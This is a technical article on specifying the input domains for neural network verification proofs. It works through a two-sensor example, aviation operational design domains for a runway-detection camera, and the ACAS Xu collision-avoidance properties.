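# Specifying the valid input domain for neural network correctness properties

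## What a verified property claims and why its input set matters

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Testing checks the network's outputs on a finite sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many, including inputs that nobody has collected. The proof applies only to inputs in the set, however, and a person has to choose that set and write it down. This is hard because the inputs a deployed network receives usually fill a small, irregular part of all the inputs it could accept, and a set that is easy to write down rarely matches that part.

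### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

From the outside, a network is a function f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, which takes n real numbers and returns m real numbers. For an image classifier the inputs are pixel intensities and the outputs are one score per class. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes the inside as a graph of simple operations: weighted sums, alternating with an activation function such as the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A property of the network usually has the form

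for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

The precondition P specifies which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition Q specifies what the output must satisfy. The verified domain is the set of inputs for which a proof has succeeded.

A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the example. Two sensors measure the same quantity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network turns the pair of readings into one number:

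f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 − |x₁ − x₂|.

Two ReLU units are enough to build it, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The postcondition is f > 0. Both sensors measure the same thing, so real readings nearly agree and lie close to the diagonal x₁ = x₂ of the unit square.

A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition P and violates the postcondition Q. If P admits the whole unit square, the point (1, 0) is a counterexample, because f = −0.5 there. Verification tools either find such a point or prove that none exists. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard file format of the field's annual contest. A specification in this format states P together with the negation of Q, so its solutions are the counterexamples. A tool that shows there are no solutions has proved the property.

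Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. For example, interval arithmetic pushes a range of values through each unit separately. When both readings in the sensor network lie in the smaller square between 0 and 0.3, it finds that each of the two ReLU units can reach 0.3 and concludes that f could fall to 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1. The true minimum is 0.2 because the two units can never be large together, but the method does not account for this and can only return "unknown". Even a sound verifier's guarantee applies only to the network as the verifier models it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes constructions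 that exploit the gap between a full-precision model and its deployed version to mislead every sound verifier known to the researchers.

Verifiers also restrict the shapes a precondition can take. The simplest is a box, with one lower and one upper bound for each input variable. A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so it can relate variables to each other. The strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1 inside the unit square is a polytope defined by six inequalities, four for the sides of the square and two for the strip.

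The most common input set in the research literature is the local robustness ball, which contains every point within a distance ε of a chosen input x₀. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate (the L∞ distance), the ball is a box with equal sides. The usual postcondition is that the network assigns every point in the ball the same class as x₀. Yang and Rinard (2019) object in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* that such a proof shows that the output is stable but not that it is correct, because a person has labelled only the point at the centre.

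### The data manifold

Meaningful inputs lie in or near a small part of the input space, which researchers call the data manifold. For the two sensors, it is the diagonal. In MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, each input is a list of 784 pixel values, and Albarghouthi remarks that most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise.

Yang and Rinard make the idea exact. Let S be the states of the world that matter, and let g(s) be the set of inputs that the network could receive when the world is in state s. The feasible inputs are then

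{x : x ∈ g(s) for some s in S}.

In the sensor example, s is the true value of the measured quantity. If each sensor errs by at most 0.05, then g(s) is a square centred on (s, s), and the squares for all values of s together form exactly the strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1. The same construction explains why engineers usually leave behaviour off the manifold undefined. The correct output for an input x is the true value in whichever states could have produced x. If no state could have produced x, there is no true value against which to judge the network's answer. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a specification should range only over inputs on the manifold.

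In most applications, nobody can write the precondition as a formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) gives the example of a car that must slow down when a stop sign appears in its camera image. The precondition would have to capture, pixel by pixel, every position, shape, angle and colour that a stop sign can have. Anyone who could write that down could program the detector directly instead of training one. The precondition is easier to write when the inputs are a few physical quantities, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu, or when an engineer can model the process g that produces the inputs.

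When no formula defines the valid inputs, researchers use data instead. Ideally, verification would cover all "reasonable" inputs, but *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) acknowledges that this set is hard to define. Its experiments therefore use balls around test points, on the assumption that any input close to a valid one is also reasonable. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the most common approach is similar and uses a union of small regions around the training inputs.

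A data distribution adds to the manifold information about how often each input occurs. An input is in-distribution if it resembles those drawn from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. An OOD input may still be possible. Suppose that the training readings all came from one cold winter and never exceeded 0.8. The pair (0.9, 0.9) is then OOD, though any warm day will produce it. The pair (1, 0) is also OOD, but two working sensors will never produce it. Whether either point belongs to the verified domain depends only on the written precondition, not on whether the point is OOD or impossible.

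### Domains that are too wide

Suppose an engineer takes the whole unit square as the precondition for the sensor network, since each reading ranges from 0 to 1. The verifier returns (1, 0). This is an invalid counterexample because it could not occur in operation with both sensors working, and it shows that the precondition is too wide. No verifier can prove the property over the square, because it is false there, but it holds comfortably over the strip, since f ≥ 0.4 wherever the readings differ by at most 0.1.

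Tightening the bounds does not help. The strip contains both (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the smallest box around it is still the unit square, and any smaller box excludes real readings. The precondition has to relate x₁ to x₂, which a single box cannot do.

Networks of practical size fail in the same way. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) required a digit classifier to be confident whenever it labels an image 0 or 9. A conventional verifier that searched all images found noise images that the network had labelled 0 or 9 with low confidence. Xie and colleagues consider this a general weakness of properties that range over every possible input, since the counterexamples are often out-of-distribution and give the engineer little information. Verification contests do not filter out such counterexamples either. Under the rules that Kaulen and colleagues report, a tool earns ten points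 for either a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and the organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. This confirms that the input violates the property as written, without testing whether the input could ever occur.

Calling a counterexample invalid means claiming that the input cannot occur under the operating conditions, and that claim can be wrong. If a sensor can get stuck at 0, the network may well receive the reading (1, 0), and the verifier has found a real fault. An engineer who narrows the precondition until the counterexamples disappear, without establishing why each one is impossible, may be hiding real faults.

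A property that holds over a set of inputs also holds over every subset of it, so a successful proof over a wide domain is strictly better than one over a narrower domain within it.

### Domains that are too narrow

If the engineer cuts the verified strip off at x₁ ≤ 0.8, perhaps because the winter log stopped there, the proof still succeeds with the same bound, f ≥ 0.4. If real readings are spread evenly along the diagonal, the proof omits a fifth of them; if they are spread evenly over the strip's area, it omits about 18% (0.035 out of 0.19). Coverage, the share of operating inputs inside the verified domain, is therefore around 80%. This particular network happens to behave well at (0.9, 0.9) too, but the proof doesn't establish this, since a network that went badly wrong above 0.8 would have passed the same check.

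A verifier tends to find a counterexample when the domain is too wide, but its output doesn't reveal when the domain is too narrow, because the result is "holds" for both the full domain and a truncated one. The only way to detect the gap is to take real inputs that weren't used to define the domain and count how many fall inside it.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, found that small neighbourhoods around the MNIST training images covered 0% of the test images. Even the closest two images of the same digit were much further apart than 0.05, the largest perturbation in the 2021 verification contest (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). Enlarging the balls does not solve this. For one image of a handwritten 1, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) reports that the closest of 6,000 training images of that digit is 0.5294 away in L∞ distance, but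 an adversarial example, an image altered so that the network misclassifies it, is only 0.2 away. Any ball around the first image that is large enough to include the second also contains the altered one, so the property is false over that ball. Balls work better for the sensor network. A ball of radius ε around a point on the diagonal has a worst case of 0.5 − 2ε, so the property holds for every radius below 0.25, and a few balls can cover the whole diagonal.

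Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured both sides of this trade-off for text. They turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and trained a network to recognise medical questions. They drew a cube around each of 989 medical training sentences, then generated 11,209 variants of those sentences by misspelling, dropping and reordering words and by rephrasing. With cubes of half-width 0.005, the verifier proved the property for 97.86% of the cubes, but only 10 of the variants, or 0.09%, fell inside any of them. With a half-width of 0.05, the cubes contained 28.49% of the variants, but the verifier could prove the property for only 5% of the cubes. A single large box around all the medical sentences, shrunk to exclude the non-medical ones, contained 37.13% of the variants, but the verifier could not prove the property for it. Because the variants are machine-made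 alterations of existing sentences, the 0.09% if anything overstates how many real questions the small cubes would contain; questions that patients write from scratch presumably land further away.

The meaning of "97.86% verified" depends on what is being counted. Here it is the percentage of regions verified, which doesn't show how many operating inputs those regions contain.

A domain can also include impossible inputs while leaving out ordinary ones. For example, the box with both readings between 0 and 0.8 includes the impossible pair (0.8, 0), where f = −0.3, but leaves out the ordinary pair (0.9, 0.9).

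### Vacuous proofs

A domain can be so narrow that it contains no real input. In the box with x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.4, the readings differ by 0.2 to 0.4, so f ≥ 0.1 throughout and the proof is correct. But working sensors never produce these pairs, so the guarantee is vacuous. Casadio and colleagues point out that the same could in principle happen with text, where every region could be verified without containing a single unseen sentence.

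A sign error or a forgotten rescaling can leave a precondition P that no input satisfies, such as one that requires both x₁ ≤ 0.2 and x₁ ≥ 0.8. The property "for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))" is then true of every network. A tool that looks for counterexamples will correctly report that there are none, often very quickly. A simple precaution is to check that a few recorded inputs satisfy P before starting the verifier.

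### The order of work

Albarghouthi thinks specification is harder than verification, and most of the work does happen outside the verifier. An engineer first states the operating conditions in words that a domain expert can dispute, such as that both sensors are working and each errs by at most 0.05. The engineer then turns those words into a set of inputs, which here is the strip |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1 within the unit square. If the system also has to work when a sensor is stuck, the strip is the wrong domain because it excludes (1, 0).

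The engineer then encodes the set in a form that the verifier accepts, in this case six linear inequalities, and checks whether the encoded set contains any recorded readings, what share of new readings it contains, and whether the verifier's counterexamples could really happen. If an answer looks wrong, the engineer revisits the set or the conditions behind it.

The last step is to check the inputs during operation. A proof over the strip applies to a pair of readings only if the pair lies in the strip, but the network returns a number for any pair. A runtime monitor, a check that runs beside the network, can compute |x₁ − x₂| for each pair and switch to a fallback when the difference exceeds 0.1. Without a monitor, if a sensor fails and takes the system outside the verified domain, the network keeps returning outputs that look no different from the rest.

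## Stating the operating conditions: the operational design domain

Before specifying a set of inputs, engineers have to state the conditions in which the system will work. One sentence was enough for the two sensors, but the statement can run to many pages for a car or an aircraft. Engineers call these stated conditions, for which they design the system, the operational design domain (ODD). An ODD describes the world, such as distances, weather and runway types, whereas a precondition describes the numbers that reach the network. Translating an ODD into a precondition is hardest when the inputs are images.

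### From road vehicles to aircraft components

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) traces the term "operational design domain" (ODD) to automated driving and to J3016, a taxonomy from the standards body SAE International. There it means the conditions under which an automated driving system should operate safely, such as the environment type, the region and the time of day. A later road-vehicle standard, ISO 34503 (2023), covers how to write down an ODD.

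The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the idea in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper distinguishes the operational domain (OD), which gives the operating conditions of the whole system, from the ODD, which refines them for the machine-learning component inside it. EASA makes this distinction because aircraft designers already record operating conditions, but not in enough detail to select training data. An OD might specify daytime flight, while the ODD of a camera-based component also needs ranges for image brightness, contrast and vibration blur.

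An ODD's ranges can be narrower than the OD's, for example by covering only better weather, and then the system needs another way to cope with the weather that the ODD excludes. Occasionally the ODD is wider, because training on a broader range can improve the network's performance. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Escorihuela and colleagues, 2023) contrasts its approach with the one used for self-driving cars. Developers of those cars build their ODDs from scenarios, whereas the paper starts from the parameters of the data and the kinds of data that a component can encounter in operation.

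The aviation documents are still provisional. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE is writing the matching industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). At that time SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Anyone who cites these texts in a safety argument should record which version they used.

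### Writing the ODD for a landing camera

Dario and colleagues give an ODD for a network that finds the runway in images taken during a landing. Its core is the "generic landing approach cone", a set of ranges for the aircraft's three position coordinates and three attitude angles. They also state conditions on the runway, the light and the weather in words. The table lists these. They assume that satellite positioning and inertial sensors are used to check position and attitude; the other entries in the last column are illustrative.

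| Parameter | Permitted values | How to check it in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the approach track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Satellite positioning |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° of descent | Satellite positioning |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | Satellite positioning |
| Roll, pitch, yaw | −10° to 10°, −8° to 0°, −10° to 10° | Inertial sensors |
| Time of day | Clear daylight | Clock, date and position |
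| Weather | No fog, rain or other adverse weather | Weather report or pilot |
| Runway | Distinctive markings, fully visible, and the only one whose cone contains the aircraft | Airport database for markings and layout; pilot for obstructions |

The applicant first lists the ODD's parameters, which EASA wants drawn from a description of how people will use the system, including what happens when it is not performing as expected. EASA's landing example lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus brightness and contrast for the camera. The applicant must then trace each ODD parameter back to the corresponding OD parameter, if there is one. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) notes that the definitions of the OD and the ODD are central to learning assurance, EASA's process for showing that developers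 have found and corrected the errors in a network's training. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), however, EASA gives only limited guidance on how to carry operating assumptions from the whole system down to the component. The paper proposes applying safety-by-design methods, which build protection against errors into a system from the start.

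Next come the ranges, and with them the dependences. EASA's guidance allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, and the choice of parameters decides how often that happens. Suppose the engineer describes the aircraft's sideways position in metres instead of degrees. If y is the offset from the centreline and d the distance, both measured from the same point on the runway, the 4° limit becomes

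|y| ≤ d · tan 4°.

At 3 nautical miles (5,556 m) this allows about 389 m to either side, but at 0.08 nautical miles (148 m) it allows only about 10 m. A box that permits 389 m at every distance would therefore include an aircraft 148 m from the runway and 389 m to the side, where no landing aircraft should be. The same cone becomes a box when the sideways limit is written in degrees. Verifiers handle constant limits most easily, so choosing parameters that make the limits constant saves work later.

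Changing units does not remove every dependence between parameters. At a northern airport, six in the evening is light in June and dark in December, so a fixed range of clock times would not match daylight hours all year. The sun's height above the horizon is a better parameter because it accounts for time, date and latitude.

Exclusions should also be checked in case they remove ordinary operations. The ODD in the table requires the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of only one runway. If two parallel runways start level with each other and are 300 m apart, an aircraft lined up with one is also within 4° of the other whenever it is more than about 2.3 nautical miles out (300 m / tan 4° ≈ 4,290 m). The first part of an ordinary approach then falls outside the ODD, although all six numbers are in range.

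Finally, EASA asks experts in the surrounding system and in the component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies. The review also has to cover conditions stated only in words, such as "no adverse weather". Two pilots may disagree about whether thin haze counts as adverse, and a test engineer can't sort images by this condition until someone sets a measurable limit, such as a minimum visibility.

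### From the parameters to the images

The six numerical ranges amount to twelve inequalities. The images they allow are another matter. Let p be the six numbers, let w stand for everything else that affects the picture (the runway's surface, the surrounding land, the light, dirt on the lens), and let g(p, w) be the image that results. The precondition is then

{g(p, w) : p in B, w in W},

where B is the box and W contains all the surroundings that the ODD permits. This is Yang and Rinard's construction from the previous section, with each state of the world split into a part that the engineer has listed and a part that the engineer has not. B takes a few lines to write. Nobody can write out W, and EASA concedes that codifying every possible image background is impossible.

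A box around the images themselves, with one range for each pixel value, is simpler to specify but includes pictures of noise. In EASA's landing example, an image has 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. As the aircraft moves around inside the cone, the bright runway markings and the darker ground pass over many of the same pixels, so those pixels need wide ranges. Each can then take any value in its range regardless of its neighbours. The unit square in the sensor example has the same problem in far fewer dimensions.

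A polytope can relate pixels to one another, but it still cannot separate all valid images from invalid ones. If two valid images show the runway in different places, their pixel-by-pixel average is a double exposure with two faint runways. Every box or polytope that contains both originals also contains their average, so no precondition of either shape can admit all the valid images and exclude all the double exposures. Engineers can approximate g with a camera model or a generative model, but the ODD does not provide one.

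The step is much shorter for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are already quantities such as distances, angles and speeds. How the ODD is checked still matters, though. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, read EASA's concept paper as requiring evidence of stable and robust behaviour across the whole ODD, including its rare cases. They run simplified collision-avoidance networks at every point of a grid over the ODD. A lookup table stores the right answer wherever a network's output disagrees with the specification, so the combined system is correct at every grid point.

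However, a real encounter between two aircraft usually falls between grid points, and unless the system rounds its inputs to the grid, the check does not apply to that encounter. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier design that divided a reduced part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to show, box by box, where the network agreed with the table. That kind of proof also covers the points between grid points. Readers of a claim of "100% correct over the discretized ODD" should therefore ask what happens to an input that is not on the grid.

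### Whether the data fill the ODD

A proof doesn't depend on how many data points lie in the verified domain, but data still matter because the network learns from them. They also matter when nobody can write W down, because engineers then derive the precondition from recorded inputs, and any gap in those inputs leaves a gap in the verified domain.

The first check is whether the data belong to the ODD. Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public collection of runway images, and found that only 7,868 of its 12,212 synthetic training images, about 64%, lay inside the landing cone. They removed the rest before training. Since they checked only the cone, not the weather or obstruction conditions, 64% is an upper limit on the share that meets the full ODD.

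EASA distinguishes representativeness from completeness, which means that no part of the ODD lacks data. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into cells, and count the data points in each cell. Ten intervals for each of the six numerical parameters make a million cells, and 7,868 images can occupy less than 0.8% of them. Three intervals each make 729 cells, with nearly eleven images per cell on average, but each cell then spans about one nautical mile of distance, over which a runway's apparent size changes greatly. The images also come from only 27 runways, so even a cell with many images may show very little variety on the ground.

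A smaller check looks at two parameters at a time. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and dividing each parameter into ten intervals gives 1,500 cells to fill. This check can miss a gap that appears only for a particular combination of three values. EASA also mentions principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two or three directions in which they vary most, so that a person can look for empty areas in a plot. The plot will not show a gap in some other direction. EASA's guidance draws on the MLEAP research project, which concluded that engineers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

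Data are representative if they follow the distribution of the inputs the network will receive in operation. For a single parameter, an ordinary statistical test can check this, and EASA names the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test among others. Suppose that 20% of real landings take place before ten in the morning, but 50% of the recorded ones did. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which here is at least 0.3. With 100 independent landings, chance alone produces a gap above 1.36/√100 ≈ 0.14 only about 5% of the time, so the recordings do not represent operations. The sample size is the number of landings rather than frames, because a thousand frames from one approach are nearly copies of each other. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a given runway on the same side of the split between training and validation for a similar reason.

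These single-parameter tests capture little of what the images look like. For images, EASA describes a discriminator, a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it is in-distribution. This probability should be high for datasets known to be in-distribution and low for those known to be out-of-distribution.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If real approaches cluster around a 3° descent, a dataset that fills every cell equally is complete but over-represents steep and shallow approaches. Any percentage measured on that dataset, including coverage, is then a poor estimate of its value in service. An engineer can keep the even dataset for finding gaps and weight its cells by how often they occur in operation when estimating coverage.

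### Inside the ODD, in-distribution, or handled correctly

Dario and colleagues distinguish three sets of inputs that people often treat as the same. The ODD, projected onto the input space, contains every image that complies with the stated conditions. The in-distribution set contains images drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The model scope contains the images that a particular network handles correctly, so two networks trained on the same data have different scopes. Nobody can map the model scope fully, since that would require knowing the right answer for every possible image.

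Three yes-or-no memberships give eight combinations. In two of them the answers agree, either all yes or all no. The table gives an invented landing image for each of the other six, where the answers differ.

| Inside the ODD | In-distribution | Handled correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | An ordinary clear-day approach on which the network marks a taxiway as the runway |
| Yes | No | Yes | A desert airport, unlike any in training, where the network finds the runway |
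| Yes | No | No | A clear winter day with snow on the fields, absent from training, on which the network misses the runway |
| No | Yes | Yes | An image from 3.5 nautical miles, a distance common in an unfiltered training set, with the runway found |
| No | Yes | No | The same distance, with the runway missed |
| No | No | Yes | Light fog, never seen in training, through which the network still finds the runway |

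Dario and colleagues' diagram places the in-distribution set and the model scope inside the ODD, which rules out the last three rows. They say they chose this because training data ought to be collected that way and nobody should feed the network images from outside the ODD. But 36% of LARD's training images lay outside the cone, which shows that an unfiltered dataset does not fit the diagram.

"Correct" also needs a definition. Dario and colleagues accepted a detection if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. They counted the whole image as an error if the network missed a runway or detected a spurious one. Under the more usual limit of 50%, the same network would have a larger model scope. The network made an error on about 20% of 2,212 test images of runways it had not seen. Their figures also imply error rates of about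 20% for images inside the landing cone and 22% for those outside it, so whether an image met the ODD's position and attitude limits barely predicted whether the network would be correct in this test.

A verified domain is different from all three. If the postcondition is that the output is correct, a successful proof places the verified domain inside the model scope, whatever the training data looked like. The verified domain can include out-of-distribution inputs, such as warm-day sensor readings that are missing from a winter log. The engineer has to show separately that the verified domain contains the ODD, which is difficult for images because there is no formula for g. If the postcondition is only that the output is stable, the proof doesn't establish that the verified domain lies inside the model scope.

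### How an ODD goes wrong

The hardest error to find in an ODD is a missing parameter. Dario and colleagues degraded their test images while leaving the recorded position and attitude unchanged. Strong defocus blur raised the share of images with an error from 20% to 62%, and strong noise raised it to 82%. Their ODD doesn't include blur or noise, so a degraded image is as acceptable under it as the original.

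In testing, a missing parameter shows up as failures that the listed parameters do not explain. For example, two groups of images may have the same distances, angles and times of day, yet the network does much worse on one of them. This is easy to miss if the engineer splits the data at random, because the training and test images then share the peculiarities of each airport. Holding back whole airports, or all flights with one camera, is more likely to reveal the problem. Once identified, the parameter needs its own range, and EASA expects requirements that emerge during development in this way to be fed back to the system's safety assessment. Expert review can also find missing parameters, but only those that an expert thinks of.

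Another failure occurs when the ODD permits a combination of values but the data contains no examples of it. Suppose an ODD allows any runway direction and any daylight hour, but all the recordings of west-facing runways were made in the morning. Separate histograms of direction and hour both look full, even though there are no images of west-facing runways in the evening, when the sun shines straight into the lens. The test score doesn't reflect this gap because the test set has no such images either, so finding it requires counting the images for each combination of direction and hour.

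The right response to an empty cell depends on whether the combination can occur. EASA asks developers in its guidance to identify infeasible corner cases, meaning extreme combinations that cannot happen. Developers can exclude these by specifying how the ranges depend on each other. Otherwise, a verifier may return them as invalid counterexamples. Evening landings on west-facing runways can occur, so if that cell is empty, the engineer can record more of them, add synthetic images, or exclude the combination and accept that pilots can't use the system on those approaches. A proof has an advantage over testing here because it covers an empty cell as thoroughly as a full one, provided the precondition includes the images that belong there.

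ODD conditions that no sensor measures cause a third problem. The landing ODD rules out fog, but LARD's image records don't include weather or lighting. Dario and colleagues therefore checked only the landing cone, and a foggy image taken from a permitted position passes that check. When they added strong artificial fog, the share of images with an error rose from 20% to 29%, while every recorded parameter stayed in range. An ODD condition with no matching column in the data is a warning sign in a test report, because nobody can tell which test results came from inside the domain.

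EASA's guidance requires applicants to specify how the system will monitor its ODD, so engineers must decide early how to measure each condition. They can add a sensor or estimate the condition from the image. Low contrast can indicate fog, for example, although a low-contrast runway on a clear day would trigger the same alarm. A person can also check the condition. EASA's landing example is for pilots flying in daytime under visual flight rules, who have to judge the weather anyway, and the guarantee then depends partly on their judgement. If neither a sensor nor a person can check a condition, the engineer can extend the ODD to cover the cases it was meant to exclude and verify the network on them too. Otherwise the condition remains an unchecked assumption, which the engineer should state alongside the guarantee.

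## Inputs that are physical quantities: the ACAS Xu boxes

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its inputs are a few physical quantities. It advises an aircraft, the ownship, to turn when another, the intruder, threatens to come too close. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics. An early prototype replaced the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for this prototype in *Reluplex*, and other researchers have since tested their own verifiers on them.

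### The networks and their inputs

Seven quantities describe an encounter, and each network receives five of them.

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | ρ | 0 to 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) |
| Bearing of the intruder from the ownship's nose | θ | −π to π |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | ψ | −π to π |
| Ownship speed | v_own | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
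| Intruder speed | v_int | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |

Angles increase counterclockwise, so a positive bearing means the intruder is on the left. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes these ranges from the ones used to train the networks.

The remaining two quantities determine which network runs. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers reduced to nine values: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. This gives 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units. Every network scores the same five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5° per second), and strong left and strong right (3° per second).

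*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the developers split the controller into small networks because of hardware constraints, but that these networks also turned out to be easier to verify. Because of the split, a precondition has to specify which networks it applies to as well as a box of inputs.

Boxes suit these five inputs because each has natural limits and, unlike the two sensor readings, they hardly constrain one another. An intruder 20,000 feet away can have any bearing, heading and speed, so nearly every point in the full box describes a possible encounter. The choice of coordinates also helps, as it did with the landing cone. A range of distances and a range of bearings form a box, although the region they describe has curved edges on a map.

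The previous advisory is less independent than the other inputs. The system issued it a second earlier, based on where the aircraft were then, so some combinations of previous advisory and position may never arise. The combinations that do arise depend on how the networks behave, and an engineer can't express them as a range.

### The first four properties

The table gives the exact bounds from the appendix to *Reluplex*. Where the appendix gives only one bound for an input, the other is the limit of that input's operating range.

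| | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (ft) | ≥ 55,947.691 | ≥ 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Bearing (rad) | Any | Any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Heading (rad) | Any | Any | ≥ 3.10 | 0 |
| Ownship speed (ft/s) | ≥ 1,145 | ≥ 1,145 | ≥ 980 | ≥ 1,000 |
| Intruder speed (ft/s) | ≤ 60 | ≤ 60 | ≥ 960 | 700 to 800 |
| Networks | All 45 | The 36 whose previous advisory was a turn | 42 | 42 |
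| Condition on the "clear of conflict" score | At most 1,500 | Not the highest | Not the lowest | Not the lowest |

Properties 1 and 2 cover a fast ownship and a distant, slow intruder, so "clear of conflict" should score well. In properties 3 and 4, the intruder is close and directly ahead, so "clear of conflict" should not get the best score. Properties 3 and 4 exclude the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60 seconds or more.

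Property 4 fixes the heading at exactly 0, so its input box has no volume. A measured heading will almost never be exactly 0, which means the proof covers practically no operating inputs unless the system rounds its headings.

### Property 3 in full

Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In its box, the intruder is within 3.4° of the ownship's nose and flies within 2.4° of the direction opposite to the ownship's heading, with both aircraft near top speed. A verifier searches this box for a counterexample, which is an input where the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four.

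The share of the full input box that property 3 covers is the product of five fractions, in the same order as the inputs above:

(300 / 60,760) × (0.12 / 2π) × (0.0416 / 2π) × (220 / 1,100) × (240 / 1,200) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸,

or 2.5 parts in 100 million. This is a share of volume, which is different from coverage, and it depends on the coordinates. If distance and bearing are replaced by position on a map, so that equal areas count equally, the share drops to about 1.4 in a billion. To estimate coverage, an engineer would need records of real encounters.

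The two aircraft also spend little time in the box. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cross its 300 feet in at most 0.16 seconds. The system gives one advisory per second, so in at least five out of six such encounters it never evaluates the network inside the box.

In the encounters Property 3 covers, a turn comes too late to help. Bak and Tran count an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Starting 1,800 feet apart, the aircraft reach that distance in less than 0.7 seconds, and even a strong turn would move the ownship only about 12 feet sideways in that time. Property 3 is therefore better understood as a test of whether the network has learned something obvious than as evidence that it prevents collisions. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*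 (Jia and Rinard, 2021) calls the whole set of properties a sanity check.

### Headings on the other side of π

Headings of π and −π are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The bound ψ ≥ 3.10 admits only headings from 3.10 to π. An intruder 1° off head-on is therefore inside the box if its heading is about 3.12 but outside if its heading is about −3.12. Property 3 thus omits half of the nearly head-on encounters that its description seems to include.

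The omitted half is a mirror image of the half that the box includes, because the bearing range is symmetric. But a trained network isn't guaranteed to treat mirror images alike, so the proof doesn't cover the omitted half. Verifying a second box, with headings from −π to −3.10, would cover it and double the verified share of the full box to 5 parts in 100 million.

Property 6, which concerns a distant intruder that isn't ahead, splits the bearing into two ranges, 0.7 to π and −π to −0.7, and a verifier can check the two boxes separately. But its heading covers only a narrow range next to −π, so it leaves out the nearly identical headings just below π. Property 3 has the same gap at the −π end. The verifier's output doesn't reveal such gaps. To find one, an engineer can take an encounter that clearly belongs in the domain, shift each angle slightly in both directions, and check whether the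 precondition accepts the results.

### The 2017 verdicts

Katz and colleagues proved properties 3 and 4 on all 42 networks. For property 1, they proved 41 of the 45 cases and ran out of time on the other four. They also proved four of the remaining six properties, each concerning a single network and a particular input region. Their verifier ran out of time on property 7, which covers the full box for one network and requires that the network never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large. By 2021, according to Jia and Rinard, another verifier could analyse that property in 1.7 hours.

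Property 2 held on only one of the 36 networks it applies to. Katz and colleagues found counterexamples on the other 35, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may advise it again even though the intruder is far away.

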